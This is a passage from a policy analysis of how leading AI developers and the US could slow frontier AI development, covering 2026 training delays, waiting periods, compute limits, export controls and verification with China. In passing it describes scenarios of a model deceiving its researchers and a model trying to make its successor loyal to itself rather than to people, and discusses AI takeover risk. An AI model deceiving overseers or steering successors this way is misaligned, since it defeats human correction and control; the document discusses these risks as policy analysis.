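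Competitors took advantage of the gap, which fits the overtaking argument, but OpenAI partly recovered within weeks. If it had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it might have stayed level with Google throughout. It might also have had to withdraw the model for misleading users, which could have hurt it more than a few weeks in third place did. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence about the effects of pure restraint than the Mythos delay, because Astra had a defect that customers would have noticed.

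### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

Anthropic later postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, and reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

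The extra time is mainly for protecting the model's weights from theft and improving its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Many of the first group came from the teams that train new models, so moving them also left fewer people to do that work.

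Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back full internal use of one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays in launching models "costly". Existing products stayed on sale, including Fable 5.2, which was three weeks old. Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period for each newly trained model that advances the frontier, during which staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research on making future models more capable.

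Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks overall, because the company can keep improving models built on its existing base while it waits. The delay is to pre-training, which is only one stage of the work and, by the estimate Qian cites, now takes a small share of the compute. Amodei would be right if the whole company stopped work for six weeks, since some of its competitors are only weeks behind.

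Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, quotes the company as saying that it had recently decided to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft. Anthropic also warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The warning shows that Anthropic took the overtaking argument seriously enough to tell investors about it, but it is not a forecast, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus.

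The same blogger objects that outsiders cannot confirm the delay. Anthropic set the original date, will decide when its security is good enough, and need not announce when training starts. He does believe the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also points out that Anthropic's warnings about AI have often come close to a product launch or a share sale, though he cannot prove the timing was deliberate. These objections are fair, but outside evaluators with the kind of access METR had could address the first by checking the training schedule, if the company let them publish what they found.

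The waiting period is harder to check because someone has to judge whether each piece of research serves safety or capabilities, and at present Anthropic makes that judgment. Critics also think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of self-improvement and a system beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that system by 84 days. He thinks a company in that position should stop unconditionally, and objects that Amodei wants a law imposing waits of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt them alone.

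Häggström acknowledges that 84 days is a high estimate of the delay because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Researchers can go on using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 20% faster, waiting two weeks for it would set them back by less than three days. The rule would therefore do little to hold Anthropic back, but it would also barely slow the feedback between AI and AI research. It would mainly give staff two weeks to examine a new model before using it to develop the next one.

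### What rivals matched

Competitors have copied some of these measures but not the delays. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has since started working with them. Admitting evaluators can embarrass a company and may expose trade secrets, but it doesn't require the company to stop training, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence about whether a rival would match a delay of several months.

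OpenAI did not respond to the November delay with one of its own. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement saying the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking other frontier companies to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement has no numerical threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. A rival could sign it and keep working at full speed. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks earlier, several weeks after Anthropic's prospectus made the training delay public.

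Google went ahead with its Gemini 4 releases while OpenAI was without a new flagship model. This is weak evidence that Google chose to exploit OpenAI's caution, because large companies plan launches well in advance and Google may have been keeping to its schedule. The effect on OpenAI was the same either way, and a company that holds a model back cannot count on its rivals to wait.

The November delay weakens the claim that no company will slow down alone. In June, Anthropic had said it would pause only if its rivals did too. Five months later, it postponed a training run and limited its use of new models without waiting for them. These steps were much smaller than the joint pause it had described. Anthropic also took them while its model led the rankings, and a company in third place might have decided differently.

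### Why the cases cannot show cause

Nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if it had released Mythos in February, or where OpenAI would stand if it had trained without interruption. Revenue was growing so quickly that a company could lose billions to a delay and still report a record year, so Anthropic's success does not prove that holding Mythos back was cheap. OpenAI might have fallen to third place on the index, behind Google and Anthropic, even without its pauses, since the lead has often changed hands when no company was pausing.

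Success could also lead to restraint. A company with a strong model can delay without much risk to its business, while one that is short of money or customers may feel that it can't. If successful companies hold back more often, restraint will be correlated with success even if every delay hurts the company that makes it. Accidents also distort the comparison. OpenAI stopped training because its systems had failed, and those failures could have harmed its business even if it had kept training.

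Companies also choose which acts of restraint to publicise. Amodei listed his nine decisions in reply to a critic, and he had good reason to describe them as costly. Outsiders rarely learn when a developer gave up a model and never recovered, or when one called an ordinary technical delay a safety measure. There are so few cases that one mislabelled delay could change the conclusion.

The effect of holding back is also hard to read from share prices, even though investors try to judge future profits. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei published his essay, so investors evidently did not panic. But the company had disclosed the training delay a month before, and a major index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them. The price had also swung far more for other reasons. Scripps News puts Anthropic's market value at $2 trillion on its first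 day of trading and around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

A company could provide better evidence by recording, before it pauses, when it expects to finish its next model and how well it expects the model to perform. Independent evaluators could then compare the forecast with the result. Without such a record, the January training run will provide little evidence. If Anthropic's next model trails its competitors, the six weeks will be one possible reason among several. If it leads, Anthropic may already have been further ahead than outsiders knew.

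## How much slowing can a leader afford, and on what terms?

The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted weeks, and OpenAI's were mostly responses to accidents. A leader could also plan a delay, using some of its months of advantage for safety work and resuming development before the follower catches up. This strategy, called "spending the lead", makes sense only if the extra months reduce the danger and the follower takes at least as long to catch up as the leader expects.

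### What the months could buy

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American company is about two months ahead of its Chinese competitor when its researchers find signs that their best model is deceiving them. A committee narrowly votes to slow down. The company confirms the deception, shuts the model down and trains weaker replacements whose reasoning people can read. Two months is very little time for this, so the government uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives it power over private industry, to move other American companies' chips to the leader. The repair time is invented, so the story is not evidence that a few months would be enough. It is more useful for showing how a government could make up for lost months by giving the leader more chips.

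In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the link between time and safety more explicit in a set of plans that differ in who is willing to slow down.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, under a strong agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government, which also protects the American lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company alone | Two to nine months |
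| D | A small group of the leading company's employees | Almost none |

By Greenblatt's rough guesses, the risk of AI taking over falls more between Plans D and C than between C and A. That would make the first few months the most valuable. But a company in Plan C also takes the danger more seriously than one in Plan D, so the extra time may not explain the whole drop.

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers would have less to copy. Under the catch-up formula, China would lose between a third and two-thirds of its speed. This is a guess, like other estimates of how much the follower depends on the leader. If it is right, the United States would have about as much time as the lower end of Plan B without any agreement with China.

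Amodei would use the time to study models that are now capable enough to deceive people and attack computers, and to let the public debate how to use them. The AI Futures Project gives a more concrete example, in which a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model instead of to people. Working more slowly would help a little, but the company needs to stop using the model until it has a remedy. It might also have to switch to a safer and more expensive design. A company with no lead would be under great pressure to skip both steps, which is a reason to keep part of a lead in reserve instead of using it up at a steady rate.

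The AI Futures Project would also prefer to save most of the slowdown for later, when the danger is greater and the models are good enough to help with safety research. A fixed limit on research compute causes most of the delay while models are still fairly weak. But a government that waits for the perfect moment may never act, and a thief could steal a more advanced model in the meantime. The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they all support a moderate trial.

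### Can extra chips replace a lead?

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States could slow down without giving up its lead. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Parrack puts the leading American laboratory's compute at 3.5 times that of the leading Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally good. The American laboratory could therefore match the Chinese one's research with 29% (1 ÷ 3.5) of the compute it could devote to research, leaving 71% for safety, security and customers. If it used 57%, twice the Chinese laboratory's research compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would grow.

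The weakest assumption is that matching a rival's research means matching its progress. If American laboratories progressed 1.9 times as fast as their rivals, their lead should have grown by almost a month every month. But it has averaged about seven months since 2023, with no clear upward trend.

One explanation is that Chinese developers make up the difference by copying. Epoch AI points out that a shortcut narrows a compute gap only if it helps the lab with less compute much more than its rival, and copying the leader does that. On Parrack's figures, copying would have to supply 0.9 of every 1.9 months of Chinese progress, or almost half. If the American lab then cut its research to the Chinese level, it would work at 53% of its former speed. By the formula for a partial slowdown, a seven-month lead would last about 28 months.

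Another explanation is that extra compute gives a laboratory a fixed head start, not a higher speed. The Institute for Progress treats it this way when it equates each doubling of compute with about 3.25 months. If the American laboratory went from 3.5 times the Chinese laboratory's compute to the same amount, a cut of 1.8 doublings, it would lose almost six months of its lead and be about one month ahead.

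Under both explanations, the matching strategy gives the United States a lot of time for safety but uses up most or all of its lead. If copying is the explanation, the United States could follow the strategy and keep its lead, provided that American developers first stopped the copying. Parrack also expects additional compute to speed up progress more as AI does more of the research. That is plausible, but it makes the past an unreliable guide that could mislead in either direction.

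His fallback argument is stronger. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. If it matched the compute China spends on research, it would have 17 times as much left over as China, and still 15 times as much if three American companies each matched that spending separately. This advantage depends on having more chips rather than on being months ahead, though outnumbering the attackers helps less when an attack has to succeed only once.

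Parrack considers three objections, which differ in how serious they are.

- *China might pool its compute while the United States does not.* If four Chinese laboratories of equal size shared their chips, they would have slightly more than one American leader. The United States could respond by pooling its own, as in *AI 2027*, but the companies would resist, and it would put a great deal of power in one place.
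- *Export controls might fail during the slowdown.* This is the most serious objection, because the whole argument rests on the compute ratio. China could not quickly make up the difference at home. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project notes that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is far behind and that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines it would need. The ratio could shrink faster through smuggling, renting or a decision in Washington to sell more chips.
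- *The United States might lose its lead by accident.* It could speed up again if China came close, but only if it noticed in time. Chinese developers now release their models quickly, which gives outsiders a warning. If Beijing told them to keep their best models secret, the warning would come later or not at all.

The last objection suggests that a leader should keep enough of its lead to notice the follower's approach and return to full speed. If that takes three months in total, a leader seven months ahead can safely give up four.

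### Promises with and without conditions

A company that slows down unconditionally needs nobody's consent, but it bears the whole commercial cost and can change its mind. Many companies therefore attach conditions. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new condition fits the idea of spending a lead, which a company can do only if it has one. But the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so the promise is least likely to apply in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners.

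Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. If every company had such a clause without those checks, one careless release could lead them all to lower their standards.

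Companies can also make the opposite kind of conditional promise, with each agreeing to slow down if the others do. Anthropic described such a joint pause in June, and Scientific American reports that it cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The magazine also quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes Anthropic's promise as one "that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay partly answers Giansiracusa, but Tech Trenches' criticism still holds, because if the promise depends on every competitor, any one of them can block the pause.

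The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way around such vetoes in 1962. Under his plan, graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), one side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whatever the other side promises, and invites a concession in return. The step should be easy to verify and small enough that the first side would remain secure if the other cheated. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in June 1963 is the usual example.

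Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators followed much the same pattern, and OpenAI matched it. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could be another such step. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, but the company has not tied this to anything its rivals do. It could let its evaluators confirm that it follows the rule, and announce how much longer it would wait if OpenAI and Google adopted the same rule. The AI Futures Project expects that trusted risk assessments would make such gradual steps possible, though any company could still break away and restart the race.

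Osgood's method suits companies better than a promise that depends on everyone, because it can begin with one company and limits what that company can lose. But it is slow, and steps of a few weeks would hardly matter if AI began to improve itself within months.

### Requiring everyone to wait

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. Fortune reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind all of them at once, with verification that each had slowed. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

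In November Amodei proposed a law under which every frontier developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. As with Anthropic's 14-day rule, how much time a company loses depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. It loses a sixth of the waiting time if the model would have made research 20% faster, and half if the model would have doubled the speed.

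| Length of wait | Delay if the model makes research 20% faster | Delay if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's rule) | 2 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| Nine months | 45 days | 135 days |

Suppose a company trains four such models a year under the 90-day rule. If each model makes research 20% faster, the waits would set the company back about two months a year, and a seven-month lead over an independent rival would last three and a half years. If each model doubled the speed of research, the waits would set the company back six months a year, and the lead would last 14 months. At today's speeds, the United States could therefore follow Amodei's rule for some time without losing its lead. The rule would slow development most if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is when the rule's supporters most want a delay.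 People who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would slow development only a little.

The AI Futures Project also proposes limits on compute. Companies would have to use at least 70% of it to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, bringing the effective total to 10%. If companies now spend half of their compute on research, as Gan assumed, that is a fifth of what they use today. At Parrack's conversion rate, they would work at about 44% of their present speed. A seven-month lead would then last about a year against an independent follower, or two years if half of the follower's speed depended on the leader.

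Any rule that exempts safety research needs someone to decide what counts as safety research, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does. The AI Futures Project would avoid much of this difficulty by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they set aside for safety. A company would have little reason to cheat by using this compute to improve capabilities, because it would be paying for work that also benefits its competitors. But the more a company has to publish, the less willing it would be to test its newest methods with this compute, which could make the safety research less relevant.

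The group's preferred rule would limit the danger directly, for example to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per company per month. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk by ordinary standards. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A risk limit would reward whatever makes a model safer rather than slowness itself, but it depends on assessors whom companies will try to influence. thezvi has the same worry about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory, and doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. A waiting period is cruder but much easier to enforce, since auditors mainly have to check dates and which model the researchers used.

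### Making the lead longer

Amodei wants to combine slowing down with stricter export controls, which would protect the American lead while companies use it up. He supports three bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends extending the lead, to gain time to manage the risks and more influence in negotiations.

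Controls can probably do this to some extent. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column from early December, cites a Reuters report that renewed limits on chips and distillation were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks. A few weeks is too short a time to separate the effects of the two policies or to know whether Chinese developers will adapt. The column defends the older policy of letting them rent advanced chips abroad, which drew business away from China's own chipmakers and may have let the United States see what the renters were doing. Cutting off that supply helps now, but it gives China more reason to build its own chips.

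The main objection to export controls is that they make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes an American debate in which many see the competition as zero-sum, won by whoever first builds something like AGI. Transformer argues that the story of a race, which companies have used to argue for export controls and other policies, undermines international cooperation. Most of the Chinese replies to Amodei's September essay attacked the chip limits, which supports this. Anthropic, by contrast, expects that a large American lead would make safety talks more productive.

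Export controls could help the United States negotiate if it were willing to relax them, for instance by selling China more chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. But Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while negotiating over safety, so China would gain little from accepting limits except the safety itself. That may be enough if Chinese leaders come to fear losing control of AI. If they don't, the controls would still give the United States more time, but they wouldn't give it any bargaining power.

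Better security is a safer way to protect a lead. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by theft or copying. Guarding a model requires nothing from China and gives it less to complain about than a chip ban does. A slowdown also gives companies time to improve security, and the AI Futures Project thinks a country that does both could end up further ahead. Copying through ordinary customer accounts will be harder to stop. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its new safeguards, and that resellers in China sell access to Claude. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary.

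So a government that plans to use its lead to slow down should begin with security. If it adds export controls, it should decide in advance what would persuade it to relax them. Otherwise the controls may keep tightening and the slowdown may never begin, as Qian expects.

### What could the United States and China verify?

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a partisan attack on the July letter, argues that a deal with China would be "unverifiable by its nature" and would slow only the United States. It points out that AI development gives off no gas that a satellite could detect. But large data centres are hard to hide, so the main difficulty is checking what the chips inside are doing.

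Within one country, auditors who work inside the companies could check most of this. The AI Futures Project thinks software could also help, for example by proving which program a chip ran without revealing the program's secrets. A company would find it hard to cheat such a system without tampering with its own machines. A state could do that tampering, so an agreement between the United States and China would probably need hardware checks as well. Inspectors could install devices that record the traffic between chips, or alter data centres so that they can run models for customers but not train new ones.

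Pre-training requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, which leaves a distinctive pattern in network traffic. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise, because much of it consists of the model generating answers, as it does for customers. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute, traffic alone will become a less reliable sign of training. Inspectors would also have to account for chips in places the agreement did not cover. The location checks in the Chip Security Act might make this easier, which is one way export controls could help an agreement.

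Most of these tools are not ready. The AI Futures Project warns that if the two countries wanted to stop quickly without preparation, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. That would be far more expensive than limiting training, so early work on verification would make restraint cheaper later, and could make it last much longer. The group estimates that the United States can gain about a year on its own, while an agreement could gain years or even decades.

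Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, describes one such agreement in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It would prohibit rapid self-improvement, aim for superintelligence around 2040, make companies publish their frontier research and let several countries reach similar levels of capability. A long pause would also be dangerous because companies would keep collecting chips and could use them all at once if the agreement failed. Kokotajlo proposes destroying chips built after the deal if it breaks down, for instance with a switch that the rival controls. This would deter a country from preparing a sudden restart, as the Soviet Union did before its 1961 nuclear tests. But each country would have to let its rival disable an important part of its economy, and neither government seems likely to accept that soon.

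The two governments have started with something much smaller. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the results at the end of November, mentioning the incident hotline and encouragement for further cooperation, but no inspections or limits on development.

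China is also building institutions without the United States. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the United States, Britain or the European Union (Euronews, 2026). However, Chinese officials signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, so China has not rejected cooperation with the West altogether.

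The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. This would not commit either country to slowing down. A hotline is a modest but sensible step before that, of the kind Osgood had in mind. It requires little of either side, and each can check whether the other reports incidents that independent researchers later uncover. It would also let both governments practice exchanging bad news before they have to rely on each other for anything more important.
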